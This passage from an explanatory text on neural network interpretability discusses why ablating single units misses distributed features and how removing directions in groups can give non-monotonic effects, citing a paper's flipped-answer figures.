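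The running example has a milder form of this problem. If the next layer reads all 768 units with the ideal weights, setting one unit to zero lowers its accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points, while setting half the units to zero lowers it from 91.7% to 83.6%. Ablating one unit at a time therefore misses distributed features, as univariate encoding does.

Removing more directions at once can have a larger effect, but directions in the same group can also counteract each other. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing more and more of the directions that ranked high in both lists raised the share of flipped answers to 31% with 96 directions, but the share fell to 10% with all 126. The paper attributes the fall to lower-ranked directions that pushed the answer the other way. Testing only the full set would have shown about a third of the effect of removing 96.
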